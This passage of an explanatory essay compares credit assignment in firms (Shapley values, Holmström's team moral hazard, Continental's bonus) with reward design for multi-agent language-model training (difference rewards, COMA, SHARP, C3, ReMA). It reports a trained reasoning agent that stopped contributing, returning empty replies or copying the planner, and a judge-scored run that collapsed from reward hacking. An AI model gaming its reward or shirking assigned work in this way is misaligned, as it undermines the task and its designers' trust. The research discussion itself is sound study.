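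A fair split doesn't necessarily create good incentives, though. If the motor division improves its special motors and the company's profit rises from $100 million to $110 million, the division's Shapley value rises by only $5 million, because the pump division gets the other half of the gain. The battery manager passed up a worthwhile machine for the same reason when the managers split every gain. The pump manager could also raise the pump division's Shapley value by $5 million by finding a better outside source of motors, even if the company kept using its own motors and earned nothing extra.

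### A reward that rises only when the result does

Marginal contribution doesn't have this weakness. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer, two researchers at NASA, turned it into a training reward in the late 1990s. If *z* stands for everything the agents do and *G*(*z*) for the overall result, agent *i* earns the difference reward

$$D_i(z) = G(z) - G(z_{-i}, c_i)$$

The last term is the result if some fixed action $c_i$ replaces agent *i*'s action and the other agents' actions stay the same. If $c_i$ means doing nothing, the reward is the agent's marginal contribution. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* compares this reward to the change in the result if the agent "had never existed". Wolpert and Tumer called the reward the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what his town would have been like without him.

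Agent *i* can't change the last term, because its action doesn't appear there. Suppose the search agent finds better sources and the report's score rises from 100 to 110. Without the search agent the report would still score 40, so the agent's reward also rises by 10, from 60 to 70. Any change an agent makes that raises its reward therefore raises the overall result by the same amount. Ng, Harada and Russell's shaping bonuses are safe for a similar reason, because they shift the total by an amount the learner can't affect.

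A shared reward is also aligned with the result, because it is the result, but it is noisy. Wolpert and Tumer, in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, compare it to stock options, which give every employee a reason to help the company but usually work better in small companies than in large ones, where it is hard for employees to see how their own work affects the share price. Subtracting the result the group would have had without the agent removes much of the other agents' effect from the agent's reward.

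Wolpert and Tumer tested this in *Optimal Reward Functions in Distributed Reinforcement Learning* on 60 simulated agents that choose which nights of the week to go to a bar. In the simplest version, each agent picks one night, and a night with *x* visitors is worth $x e^{-x/3}$, which is highest with three visitors. The overall result is the sum over seven nights. It is highest, at about 6.6, when three agents go on each of six nights and the other 42 all go on the seventh. If each agent earned an equal share of its own night's value, agents would leave the crowded night until every night had eight or nine visitors, and the total would fall to about 3.5. With the difference reward, a fourth visitor to a good night earns about −0.05, because the night is worth slightly less with four visitors than with three. An agent on the crowded night earns close to zero, which is better than −0.05, so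 the 42 have no reason to move.

Wolpert and Tumer tried six versions, in which the agents went out on one to six nights a week. The shared reward did poorly in all of them. A difference reward that compared each agent with an average one, whose visits were spread evenly over the week, did well in all of them. One that compared each agent with an agent that attended every night did poorly when the agents had only a few nights to choose. The choice of $c_i$ doesn't affect whether the reward is aligned, but it can affect how easily an agent learns from it.

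The choice matters even more to anyone who uses the number to judge a unit. The $40 million is what the pump division would earn with ordinary motors bought elsewhere. If better motors came on the market and raised that to $70 million, the motor division's marginal contribution would fall from $60 million to $30 million, although its work hadn't changed. The company might then have good reason to reconsider making motors, but it would be strange to cut the motor division manager's bonus because of the change.

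### Predicting the result that didn't happen

The bar has a simple formula, so anyone can calculate what a night would have been worth with one visitor fewer. Most tasks don't. A company can't repeat last year without its motor division, and an AI designer needs a simulator or extra runs. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, avoided the extra runs by training a model, called a critic, to predict the result of any combination of actions. Their method, COMA, gives agent *a* the advantage

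$$A^a = Q(s, \mathbf{u}) - \sum_{u'} \pi^a(u')\, Q(s, (\mathbf{u}^{-a}, u'))$$

Here *Q* is the critic's prediction in situation *s*, **u** is what all the agents did, and $\pi^a(u')$ is the probability that agent *a* would have chosen the action *u′*. The sum is the expected result if the other agents act as they did and agent *a* acts as it usually does. Nobody has to choose a default action, because the comparison uses the agent's own action probabilities.

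Suppose the search agent searches half the time and does nothing the other half. The expected result is 70, so searching earns +30 and doing nothing earns −30. Once it searches 90% of the time, the expected result is 94 and searching earns only +6. An agent that always searched would earn zero, although the report would still lose 60 points without it. A reward of zero is good for training, because the agent has nothing left to learn, but it doesn't mean the team no longer needs the search agent.

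COMA did significantly better than other methods with trained critics at controlling small armies in the video game StarCraft, with a separate agent for each unit. Each agent had a short list of possible actions, so the critic could predict the result of every action at once. A language model's action is a whole message, and there are too many possible messages to list. Later researchers have therefore either removed an agent's work or sampled a few alternatives to it.

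### SHARP: mask one worker at a time

The fullest recent attempt at removal is SHARP, from *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026). One language model plays every role. As the planner, it divides a question into subtasks. As a worker, it carries out a subtask by searching the web or running code. Each agent's reward has three parts:

$$R = 0.9 \times \text{accuracy} + 0.9 \times \text{credit} + 0.1 \times \text{tool use}$$

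Accuracy is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and all the agents share it. Tool use is the average validity of the agent's own tool calls. To calculate a worker's credit, SHARP masks that worker's contribution, lets the planner answer again, and subtracts the new accuracy from the original. If every valid tool call scores 1 and the worker makes no errors in its calls, there are four possible rewards:

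| Answer with the worker | Answer with the worker masked | Credit | Worker's total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | +1 | 1.9 |
| Right | Right | 0 | 1.0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0.1 |
| Wrong | Right | −1 | −0.8 |

The planner's credit is the average of its workers' credits, with negative ones counted as zero, multiplied by a constant. If the planner creates one useful worker with a credit of 1 and two useless ones with a credit of 0, the average is a third. Without the useless workers it would be 1, so the planner has a reason to create fewer of them. But a harmful worker lowers the planner's credit no more than a useless one does, and a planner that rightly answers a question by itself earns no credit because it has no workers.

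SHARP credits a worker with its marginal contribution, measured by removing that worker from the full team. It doesn't average over groups, as a Shapley value would, although the "S" in its name stands for "Shapley-based". Training then compares each agent's reward with the same agent's rewards in other attempts at the question, as in GRPO.

The most informative comparison is with MATPO, which also trains a planner and workers but gives them one shared reward. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

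| Benchmark | MATPO | SHARP |
|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 47.00 | 50.76 |
| GAIA-text | 31.65 | 33.70 |
| WebWalkerQA | 7.47 | 8.50 |
| FRAMES | 37.10 | 37.29 |
| Average | 30.81 | 32.56 |

The average gain over MATPO is 1.75 points, or about 6% of MATPO's score. The paper's headline figures are also relative gains, but they are much larger: 23.66% over single-agent methods and 14.05% over multi-agent ones. Each compares SHARP with the average of several methods, including some that involve no training. The largest gain over MATPO was 3.76 points on MuSiQue, the source of all the training questions. The MuSiQue test has 200 questions, so that gain is about eight questions.

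SHARP also tested giving credit to only one role. On MuSiQue, crediting only the planner added 0.6 points to the 47.00 baseline, crediting only the workers added 1.0, and crediting both added 3.76. The two kinds of credit therefore seem to depend on each other, much as motors and pumps do. The Shapley value is about 1.7 points for the planner's credit and 2.1 for the workers'. With so few questions, though, a gain of 0.6 or 1.0 could easily be chance.

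The extra runs roughly doubled the training time per batch, from 684 to 1,345 seconds, but the trained system used about 8,300 tokens per question instead of 9,100. The share of harmful subagents (those with negative credit) fell from 5.48% to 4.40%, and the share of useful ones rose from 11.03% to 12.96%. For about 83% of subagents, removal still made no difference to whether the answer was right.

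*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) also uses a method based on removal. It trains two agents, one that thinks about a mathematics problem and one that solves it, and credits them separately. This often helped, but the gains varied across models and datasets.

### What masking leaves in place

Masking a worker's reply differs from running the task without the worker. In one of SHARP's published examples, the question was what percentage of the world's Jews belonged to the largest group in 1931. The planner sent a worker to search the web, and the worker returned the correct figure, 92%. When the reply was masked, the planner noticed it was missing and guessed 85% from memory, so the worker earned full credit.

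Masking keeps the rest of the original run, so it leaves out what the planner might have done without this worker, such as sending another one or asking the question differently. It therefore overstates the loss when a colleague could easily have replaced the worker.

It also weakens the argument that the difference reward is safe, which assumes that an agent can't influence the result of the run that leaves it out. If a worker's early report leads the planner to cancel another search, the masked run lacks both the report and the search. The worker then gets credit for filling a gap it helped to create. Wolpert and Tumer recognized this problem and defined their reward to replace everything the agent's action affects, including its effects on other agents, but this is much harder to do with a long exchange of messages.

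In another example, the question was which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. The worker correctly reported that Thomas Jefferson was governor and that formal parties didn't yet exist, and the final answer repeated this. With the report masked, the planner reasoned instead from Jefferson's later association with the Democratic-Republicans. The SHARP paper presents the case as a harmful subagent. The calculation worked as intended, but a difference reward can be no better than the overall score it is calculated from, and here the benchmark expected the name of a party.

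### Replace one message and run the rest again

*The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents C3, a method that assigns credit by replacing an agent's message instead of removing the agent. C3 keeps the record of the run up to one agent's turn, has that agent write several alternative messages, and lets the rest of the team finish the task several times from each. A message's credit is its average result minus the average for the other messages.

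Suppose a reasoning agent writes two plans for solving a math problem, and a second agent tries each plan four times. If three attempts succeed with plan 1 and one succeeds with plan 2, plan 1's credit is the difference in success rates, 0.75 − 0.25 = +0.5, and plan 2's is −0.5. Comparing attempts that used the same plan gives the second agent's credit, so the same eight attempts are enough to credit both agents. This takes 10 messages (two plans and eight attempts), while eight separate runs, each with its own plan, would take 16.

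Chen and colleagues checked this credit against a more careful estimate based on 16 fresh continuations of each message. With four continuations, C3's ranking of the messages had a correlation of 0.69 with the careful estimate's (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). That is nearly as high as the 0.73 correlation between two careful estimates. A critic trained on C3's own data reached only 0.29, which suggests that the value of a message is much harder to predict than the value of a move in StarCraft.

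They then trained two-agent teams in three ways, with messages limited to 512 tokens. On MATH500, a set of math problems, C3 reached 82.8%. MAGRPO, which gives both agents one shared score, reached 74.5%, and MAPPO, which uses a critic, reached 69.3%. But with a limit of 2,048 tokens, the untrained team already scored 88.5%, so a good part of what the teams learned under the shorter limit was probably to be brief. With the longer limit, the average over four benchmarks was 63.0% before training, 64.2% with MAPPO and 65.3% with C3. C3 beat MAPPO by only about one point, though it used 37% fewer training tokens. MAGRPO's training collapsed late in the run, and its final team solved only 1.9% of the MATH500 problems.

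The credit becomes much less reliable in longer chains. Chen and colleagues split the continuations in half, ranked the opening agent's messages using each half, and compared the two rankings. The correlation was 0.64 with two agents, 0.16 with three, 0.15 with five and 0.01 with ten. This was mostly because the messages differed little in their effect. In the ten-agent chain, the opening agent only restates the problem, and nine others work on it afterwards, so it hardly matters which restatement they get. By the researchers' formula, raising the ten-agent correlation to 0.5 would take more than 100 continuations of each message.

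Chen and colleagues prove that C3 and removal also measure different things. Removing an agent's message changes what every later agent reads, so the comparison measures the value of having the agent there at all. C3 measures whether this message was better than the others the agent tends to write. A search agent that always finds excellent sources would get zero credit from C3 for every message and 60 from removal. A designer needs the C3 figure to train the agent and the removal figure to decide whether to keep it.

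C3 is exact, apart from chance, only if the record contains everything that affects the rest of the run. That was true of these mathematics teams, whose agents read only text. It often isn't true of agents that change files or send emails, because restoring the conversation doesn't undo those actions. Nils Matteson showed in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (2026) that even for pure text, giving a model the same text again doesn't exactly restore the internal state it had while writing, which adds some noise.

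A hidden influence is a worse problem than noise because, as Zhang proves, it can leave even the sign of the credit unknown. Suppose an agent chooses between two databases based on a fact that the log doesn't record, and it always succeeds. The log would be the same whether database A would have worked every time and database B only when the agent chose it, or the reverse, so no calculation from the log can show which database is better.

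### Two searchers who find the same sources

Now the writing agent has two search agents that always find the same sources. The report scores 100 with either or both, and 40 with neither.

| Measure | Each search agent | Writing agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result alone | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| Marginal contribution | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Shapley value | 16.7 | 66.7 | 100 |

Removing either searcher alone changes nothing, so each has a marginal contribution of zero. If a designer concluded that searching was useless and removed both, the team would lose 60 points. Each zero means only that the team can do without that one agent while the other remains. Companies face the same problem with a second supplier or a backup power plant.

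Zero credit could also stop both agents from learning, though in practice the problem partly corrects itself. If each searcher fails independently one time in ten, the other gets full credit on those occasions, which raises its average credit from 0 to about 6. SHARP reduces the risk further by also giving every worker the shared accuracy reward. Still, masking one worker at a time can't distinguish wasted work from useful duplication, so the 83% of subagents with zero credit may include many of each kind.

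The Shapley value still gives some credit for searching, because each searcher gets credit in the orders in which it joins before the other. Yang and colleagues suggest that the Shapley value discourages copying, since an agent that duplicates another's work earns almost no marginal credit. In the table, this holds when the other agent is already present, but the copy earns as much as the original when credit is averaged over all the orders. Adding the second searcher also raises the writing agent's credit from 60 to 66.7, although the writing agent's work hasn't changed.

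### The runs nobody has made

Exact Shapley values require the result of every possible group, and *n* agents form 2ⁿ groups. Three agents form 8 groups, ten form 1,024, and a hundred, the number of subagents that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 can use, form about 10³⁰. Removing one agent at a time takes only a hundred extra runs for a hundred agents. A designer can also estimate Shapley values from a random sample of the orders in which agents could join, but the estimates are noisier. With any of these methods, each group needs several runs because agents' results vary by chance.

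Yang and colleagues propose to save work by replaying the original run up to the removed agent's first message and rerunning only what follows. They haven't tested the idea, and it saves little when the removed agent is the planner, because the planner's message comes first.

Even a complete set of groups wouldn't settle whether the orchestrator was right to create a subagent. Zhang points out that when an orchestrator creates one, the log has no run that continues from the same point without it. Comparing different runs can be badly misleading. If an orchestrator creates subagents for 100 hard questions and gets 50 right, then answers 100 easy questions alone and gets 80 right, the subagents appear to do harm. But if the orchestrator would have got only 20 of the hard questions right alone, the subagents produced 30 more correct answers. The log doesn't show how many of the hard questions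 it would have got right alone.

SHARP's credit for the planner measures how much the planner needed a worker's reply after asking for it. That may be a lot even if the planner could have done the search just as well itself, so the credit doesn't supply the missing number. To find out whether delegating helped, the designer has to go back to the decision and run the task both ways, or have the orchestrator occasionally make the opposite choice at random. Both methods use computing power on runs that the orchestrator expects to be worse. A head office that wants to know whether it should have created its motor division can't run the company both ways, so it has to rely on an estimate of what the pump division would have earned without it.

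## Position four: reward the whole and judge the parts

Supporters of a fourth position would reward every unit on the whole result instead of dividing it, so nobody setting a bonus would need to estimate what the company would have earned without its motor division. They would still examine each unit's work, but only to find and correct mistakes.

People who share one reward may leave the work to each other. Bengt Holmström proved a theorem about this problem in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982).

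### Two partners and one income

Suppose two partners own a firm (the figures are invented). Each unit of effort by either partner adds $10 to the firm's income, and *e* units of effort cost a partner the equivalent of *e*²/2 dollars in tiredness and lost leisure. Each extra unit costs more than the last, and beyond 10 units, each costs more than the $10 it adds. Together, the partners therefore do best if each puts in 10 units. The firm then earns $200, and the effort costs each partner $50, which leaves $100.

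If they split the income equally, a partner who adds $10 to it receives only $5, and so stops at 5 units. The table compares this with two other pay rules.

| Pay rule | Effort by each partner | Income | Total pay | Income minus cost of effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the income to each | 5 | $100 | $100 | $75 |
| The whole income to each | 10 | $200 | $400 | $100 |
| $90 each if income reaches $200, otherwise nothing | 10 | $200 | $180 | $100 |

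Holmström proved that no rule for sharing out exactly what a team produces can give every member a reason to put in the best amount of effort. Let *x* be the team's output, $a_i$ member *i*'s effort, $v_i(a_i)$ the cost of that effort to the member, and $s_i(x)$ the member's pay. Effort is at the best level for the team when a little more would add exactly as much to output as it costs:

$$\frac{\partial x}{\partial a_i} = v_i'(a_i)$$

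But the member compares the cost with the extra pay, and stops when

$$s_i'(x)\,\frac{\partial x}{\partial a_i} = v_i'(a_i)$$

Both conditions can hold only if $s_i'(x) = 1$, meaning that each member's pay rises by a dollar when output rises by a dollar. But if the payments must add up to the output, total pay can rise by only one dollar, so the two conditions cannot both hold for every member of a team of two or more.

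Border (2004), in notes also called *Moral hazard in teams*, labels this a "fake proof" because it covers only pay that changes smoothly with output. For the full proof, suppose output is a dollar below what the best level of effort would produce, and nobody can tell who slacked. Any member could have caused the shortfall and saved about a dollar's worth of effort. To deter all of them, the pay rule must take about a dollar from each. In a team of ten, total pay would have to fall by about $10, but output has fallen by only $1.

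The third rule in the table avoids the problem by bringing in an outsider who keeps whatever the partners don't receive. If one partner puts in 10 units, the other can earn $90 for effort that costs $50, or put in slightly less and earn nothing. Holmström saw this as a reason for a team to have an owner who isn't one of its members.

The rule is fragile, though. If income is $199, the owner keeps all of it instead of $20, so the owner gains when the team narrowly fails. Both partners may also give up, since one working alone would need 20 units of effort, at a cost of $200, to earn the $90. Bad luck could also leave them both without pay. The theorem depends on how the members feel about risk. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, found that members who dislike risk can sometimes manage without an outsider. His "massacre" contract punishes every member but one when the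 result is poor.

### Giving every agent the full 100

The second rule in the table is unworkable for a firm, which would have to pay out $400 from an income of $200. The designer of an AI system can use it because a reward in training is only a number. The search agent and the writing agent can each receive the full 100 for their report. As with a difference reward, an agent that improves the report gains every point it adds to the score, whereas Holmström's partners can't all receive a full dollar for each dollar they add.

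Unlike a difference reward, a shared reward doesn't require an estimate of what the result would have been without the agent. Its drawback is noise, since many agents have to learn many decisions from one number.

The noise grows quickly with the number of agents. Suppose each agent in a team does its piece well half the time, independently of the others, and every good piece adds 10 points to the team's score. To improve an agent, training has to detect that the score averages 10 points higher when that agent does its piece well. For that difference to be twice its standard error (the typical size of a difference due to chance), a team of two agents needs about 4 runs, a team of ten needs 36 and a team of a hundred needs 396. One way to reduce the noise is to train fewer agents, as Moonshot AI did with Kimi K2.5 by freezing the subagents and training only the orchestrator.

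Noise does a different kind of harm in companies, because people dislike having their pay depend on luck. In *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (Holmström, 2016), his Nobel lecture, Holmström gives the best share of measured output to pay an employee in a simple model as

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1 + r\sigma^2 c''}$$

where *r* is the employee's dislike of risk, σ² is the amount of noise in the measure, and *c″* is how quickly extra effort becomes more costly. If $r\sigma^2 c''$ is 3, the employee should get a quarter of each extra dollar. Training pushes a model towards a higher average reward and takes no account of risk, so *r* is in effect zero and the best share is the whole. The designer pays for noise with extra runs.

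Holmström also has a rule that an additional measure is worth using if, and only if, it carries information about what the employee did that the existing measure doesn't. He considers this the proper reading of the controllability principle. A manager can't control how other firms perform, but their results help show how much of the manager's own result was luck. GRPO's group average serves the same purpose for agents, and using it doesn't require dividing their reward.

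### When an accurate measure does harm

Adding a bonus for whatever each unit does that is easy to measure can backfire, even if the measure is perfect. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) showed why in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, using the example of a contractor who renovates a house. The owner can easily check whether the work finishes on time, but can't measure courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice.

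Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the contractor will work a certain number of hours for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how those hours are divided between the two kinds of work. Any bonus for finishing on time, however small, then leads the contractor to spend all of them on speed. If the job is worthless without some care, the best contract is a fixed wage with no bonus, even for a contractor who doesn't mind risk.

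The usual case is less extreme. Suppose an extra hour on the measured task is worth $10 to the employer, and so is an hour on the unmeasured one. If each extra hour on the first takes 0.6 of an hour from the second, the employer gains $10 − $6 = $4, and should offer a bonus of $4 an hour instead of $10. If each extra hour takes a full hour from the second, the best bonus is zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom warn that rewarding individual projects is dangerous when people divide their time between those projects and team work, and nobody can tell who contributed what to the team.

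Their theory fits how some companies pay people. In studies of the American electronics industry, Erin Anderson and David Schmittlein found that the best predictor of whether a firm employed its own sales staff was how hard it was to measure individual sales. The employed staff earned fixed wages, while independent representatives worked entirely on commission. Similarly, in fast food, a franchisee kept at least 90% of sales after royalties, while the manager of an almost identical company-owned restaurant typically had no explicit incentive pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that the franchisee also owns the long-term value of the restaurant and so has a reason to look after it. However, these patterns don't show how much a company would lose by paying its employed managers on commission.

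Holmström once tried the opposite. He began his career as a planner at Ahlstrom, a Finnish conglomerate with 20 to 30 factories, which wanted a single mathematical model to guide its investments. The factories were slow to supply data, and their managers wanted to know which numbers would get their plans funded. Holmström then proposed charging factories for the money they borrowed, at a price set partly by an internal market. He calls that proposal a failure and now thinks attempts to bring the market inside a firm are generally misguided.

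A fixed wage has no direct counterpart in reinforcement learning, because under GRPO a model learns nothing when all its attempts earn the same reward. The closest equivalent is to drop the bonus for the easily measured task and keep the shared reward. For example, a search agent would earn no bonus for the number of relevant sources it returns, because such a bonus would discourage it from choosing the few that the writing agent needs.

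Companies can also separate the tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom find it best to give one person the easily measured tasks, with strong incentives, and another person the rest, with weak incentives. An AI designer can easily split a job this way, but the two agents then have to pass work between them, which a single agent would avoid.

### Continental's bonus for everyone

In 1994, Continental Airlines had the worst on-time record of the ten airlines that the US Department of Transportation ranked. In February 1995, it began a bonus scheme for all 35,000 hourly employees. *Quality Disclosure and Gaming* (Forbes, Lederman and Tombe, 2011) describes the rules. Each full-time employee received $65 for every month in which Continental ranked among the top five. In 1996, the company tightened the rule, paying $65 for second or third place and $100 for first.

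The partners' problem should be thousands of times worse here. A baggage handler who hurries does all the extra work but hardly changes the airline's rank, so we might expect the scheme to have no effect. The bonuses were a substantial expense for the company. They came to $2.3 million in the first month, according to Aviation Week's *Continental*. Aviation Week later reported that the total had passed $41 million by November 1996, or roughly $1,170 for each of the 35,000 employees.

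In the working paper *Firm-Wide Incentives and Mutual Monitoring at Continental Airlines* (2000), Marc Knez and Duncan Simester tested the scheme by comparing airports where the workers were eligible for the bonus with airports where they weren't. Anything that affected the whole airline equally, such as a change in fares, should cancel out. In the published version (2001), they conclude that the scheme raised performance and argue that it worked because employees belonged to autonomous work groups and monitored one another. One baggage handler can't do much about the airline's rank, but the rest of the crew can see who is holding up a flight and put pressure on them.

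The bonus was part of a larger turnaround plan. Continental also scheduled more time between flights and replaced or moved the senior manager at every airport. The comparison between airports removes the effect of these changes only if they helped both groups of airports equally.

Other airlines copied the idea with less success. TWA's employees earned a bonus in 4 of the first 12 months of its scheme, compared with 10 at Continental. United's employees earned one bonus in the first year, and those at American Airlines and US Airways earned none. These three schemes came later, when the ranking had grown to between 17 and 20 airlines, and they paid out only for first or second place, or for first place alone. Two small carriers, Hawaiian and Aloha, held first place almost every month for years. Employees have little reason to change how they work if they never reach the target.

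Rewarding the whole also doesn't help if the measure of the whole is poor. The government counted a flight as late only if it arrived at least 15 minutes behind schedule. Forbes and her colleagues found that Continental's flights took about 13% less time to taxi to the gate when they landed on course to be 15 to 16 minutes late than when they landed on course to be less than 10 minutes late. Some crews hurried, and some reported false times. In the researchers' simulations, selectively cutting taxi times this way could raise an airline at least one place in the ranking. They found no such pattern at airlines without a bonus, or at the three whose bonus targets were out of reach.

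### The agent that stopped contributing

The most direct evidence against a shared reward for language-model agents comes from *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025). The paper studies ReMA, a method in which one model plays two roles. A "meta-thinking" agent plans how to solve a mathematics problem, and a "reasoning" agent does the calculations. The agents take turns, and every turn gets the same credit, based on the final answer.

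After training, the reasoning agent often returned an empty reply or copied the planner. One problem was to count the arrangements of the letters in ELLIPSE. The planner accounted for the two Ls but not the two Es, and calculated 7!/2! = 2,520 by itself. The reasoning agent returned an empty reply, then gave 2,520 as the final answer. The correct answer is 7!/(2! × 2!) = 1,260.

To measure this laziness, Zhang and colleagues blocked the model's attention to one agent's message and recorded how much the model's predictions for the next message changed. During ReMA training, the reasoning agent's influence fell almost to zero while the planner's grew. They also compared accuracy on the 500 problems in MATH500.

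| Version | Correct answers on MATH500 |
|---|---|
| Untrained agents | 75.0% |
| Trained with ReMA | 74.4% |
| Trained with ReMA, with instructions not to give trivial replies | 75.6% |
| Trained with the repaired method | 78.4% |

The fall from 75.0% to 74.4% is only three questions and could easily be chance. Across seven benchmarks, ReMA raised the average from 50.2% to 52.0%. The more serious problem is that the team did worse than a single agent trained with ordinary GRPO, which averaged 55.1%.

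Holmström's theorem doesn't explain this laziness, because the agents lose nothing by working harder and each one gets the full reward. Zhang and colleagues trace it to the training formula, which divides each run's update by the number of turns in the run. A turn therefore counts for 1/2 in a two-turn run and 1/4 in a four-turn run. If both runs succeed, training reinforces the choices in the two-turn run twice as strongly. Early in training, the runs with a lazy agent were consistently shorter than the others.

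The derivation is weaker than it looks, because the same division also affects failed runs. Zhang and colleagues write that a short failed run gets a smaller penalty than a long one, but under their own formula it gets a larger penalty per turn. If short and long runs succeed equally often, the extra reinforcement for short successes and the extra penalty for short failures cancel out on average. The division can therefore speed up a shift towards short runs where short runs already succeed more often, as they might on easy questions, but it doesn't explain why the shift would begin.

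Removing the division helped in practice. When Zhang and colleagues put it back into their repaired method, accuracy fell from 52.3% to 47.9% on OlympiadBench, a set of harder problems. The repaired method also makes two other changes. Each message earns a small bonus for its influence on the next one, averaged over similar messages in other runs. The reasoning agent can also discard its earlier work and start again, and it earns a reward when ignoring that work makes a correct final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely. Accuracy fell to 45.3% without the influence bonus and to 50.6% without the restarts.

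With all three changes, the team averaged 58.4% over the seven benchmarks, compared with 55.1% for the single agent. With a larger model, the team averaged 62.5% and the single agent 58.1%. So a team can learn from a reward for the whole result, but here it also needed a measure of each agent's part. Influence is a risky measure because a confident mistake can influence the next message as much as a good idea. Zhang and colleagues give the bonus a weight of only 0.1, so the shared result still matters most.

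### Judging people without a formula

Most employees don't work under a bonus formula. Holmström observes that companies use pay for performance sparingly and rely instead on rules, job design and the prospect of promotion. This leaves a lot to a superior's opinion. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, lists models of such subjective assessment among the advances in incentive theory during the 1990s.

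The advantage of judgement is that a superior can consider things nobody thought to put in a formula. The managers of the snowy department store did this when they praised the head cleaner for a month in which the cleaners overspent.

But people also adapt to being judged. Holmström's lecture describes employees who pander to their superiors or lobby them, and who concentrate on whatever their superiors can see. Some companies respond by basing raises and promotions on seniority, which weakens the incentive to impress anyone. The judge may also be biased. An owner who keeps whatever the bonus pool doesn't pay out has a reason to find fault. The bank staff whose pay depended on the units they checked had a reason to overlook problems.

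Holmström's case rests mainly on theory and on observation of how firms work. It explains why judgement is so common, but doesn't show how much better or worse a company would do if it replaced a formula with a subjective bonus.

Separating judgement from pay may also be harder with people than it sounds. Holmström thinks that employees' desire to impress their superiors explains why a change in the accounting system alone can have a large effect on behaviour. If a head office starts to publish each division's costs "for information only", its managers will still take this as a sign of what to work on. An AI designer can separate judgement from reward more easily, because a score that isn't part of the reward doesn't affect training unless somebody acts on it.

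### Asking a model which agent failed

Nobody can read every log of a large team of agents, so designers would like a language model to read the record of a failed run and name the agent and the step responsible. Shaokun Zhang and colleagues tested this in 2025 with Who&When, a dataset of failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. The best method they tried named the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step only 14.2% of the time. Models have improved greatly since then, so these figures are a starting point.

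Part of the difficulty will remain even with a much better judge, because a failure doesn't always have one cause. Suppose the search agent returns an outdated figure and the writing agent doesn't check its date. If either had done its job, the report would have been right, so each made the whole difference. Now suppose the search agent's figure is wrong and the writing agent also misunderstands the question. Correcting either mistake alone would still leave a bad report, so by the same test neither made any difference. A judge who has to name one agent must follow some convention, such as blaming whichever made the first mistake.

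That convention has its own drawback. One method for training a single model finds the first error in a failed run and marks every later step as invalid. Yang and colleagues object that in a team, later agents may be trying to repair the damage. If a database agent returns the wrong table and an analyst notices and asks for another, the analyst has done something useful, even if the run still fails. For failed runs, they propose penalizing the harmful step and rewarding attempts at repair, but they haven't tested this in experiments.

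Zhang, Li and colleagues tried something similar to feeding such judgements straight into training. They used a separate model to score each turn in ReMA. Training collapsed after about 30 steps, which they blame on reward hacking. Their experiment isn't a clean test, however, because they added the score to the ratio that compares the new policy with the old one, instead of to the reward. ReMA with a smaller model also collapsed after 20 steps without any judge.

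An unreliable judge is much less dangerous as a source of suggestions than as a source of rewards. Suppose it blames the search agent for a series of bad reports. The designer can rewrite the search agent's instructions, run the same tasks again and compare the scores for the whole reports. If the scores don't rise, the mistaken diagnosis has wasted one batch of runs, and the designer can restore the old instructions and try the writing agent next. If the designer had used the same diagnosis to set the reward, training would have changed the search agent's behaviour whether or not the reports improved.

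## How much do the parts depend on one another?

People who argue for different ways of dividing a result often have different organizations in mind. If a company owns a hotel chain and a cement works, it can score each on its own profit and leave almost nothing unassigned. If it makes motors and pumps, the same method leaves $40 million unassigned. *The Costs of Organization Structure* observes that most accounting procedures ignore this difference and treat divisions as independent, in the hope that the best decisions for each division will add up to the best outcome for the company.

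### Simon's nearly separate rooms

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, described an intermediate case in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He called a system nearly decomposable if it meets two conditions:

1. In the short run, each part behaves almost independently of the others.
2. In the long run, each part depends on the others only in an aggregate way, through something like a total or an average.

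His example is a building with thick walls between the rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles inside each room. Temperatures even out quickly within a room but much more slowly between rooms. We can ignore the other rooms when predicting a cubicle's temperature an hour from now. To predict it several days ahead, we need the other rooms' average temperatures but not the temperatures of their individual cubicles.

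The hotels and the cement works are nearly independent if they share only a source of capital. The hotel manager can ignore cement from day to day. Over time, heavy borrowing by the cement works may raise the interest rate the whole company pays, but the hotel manager only needs to know the rate. Residual income includes that rate in its capital charge, so separate scores should work well.

The special motors do not meet the first condition. If the motor engineers change the length of a shaft this week, the pump engineers may have to redesign a casing next week, and they could not learn of the change from a total or an average.

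### The surplus as a measure of dependence

For two units, a simple measure of dependence is the part of the result that neither produces alone:

$$\text{surplus} = v(\text{A and B}) - v(\text{A}) - v(\text{B})$$

where *v* is the result that a unit or group achieves. The second row of this table is the motor and pump example, and the others use invented figures.

| Case | A alone | B alone | Together | Surplus |
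|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels and cement | 20 | 40 | 62 | 2 |
| Motors and pumps | 20 | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Each agent has half of a password | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Two search agents find the same sources | 20 | 20 | 20 | −20 |

Scoring each unit by what it achieves alone accounts for 97% of the result in the first row, 60% in the second and none of it in the third. In the last row, the units can replace each other, so the same method credits 20 points twice.

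Like marginal contribution, the surplus depends on what a unit could do without its partner, so it would shrink if better motors came on the market. It can also overstate how much the units affect each other from day to day, because it compares having a whole unit with not having it. Once the two divisions have agreed on a motor design and delivery schedule, most of the motor manager's daily decisions may not affect pumps at all.

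Dependence also varies with where the organization draws the boundaries between units. If the company merges the two divisions, the $40 million falls inside a single unit. Head office no longer has to divide it, but the manager of the merged division does.

### How companies pay managers whose units depend on each other

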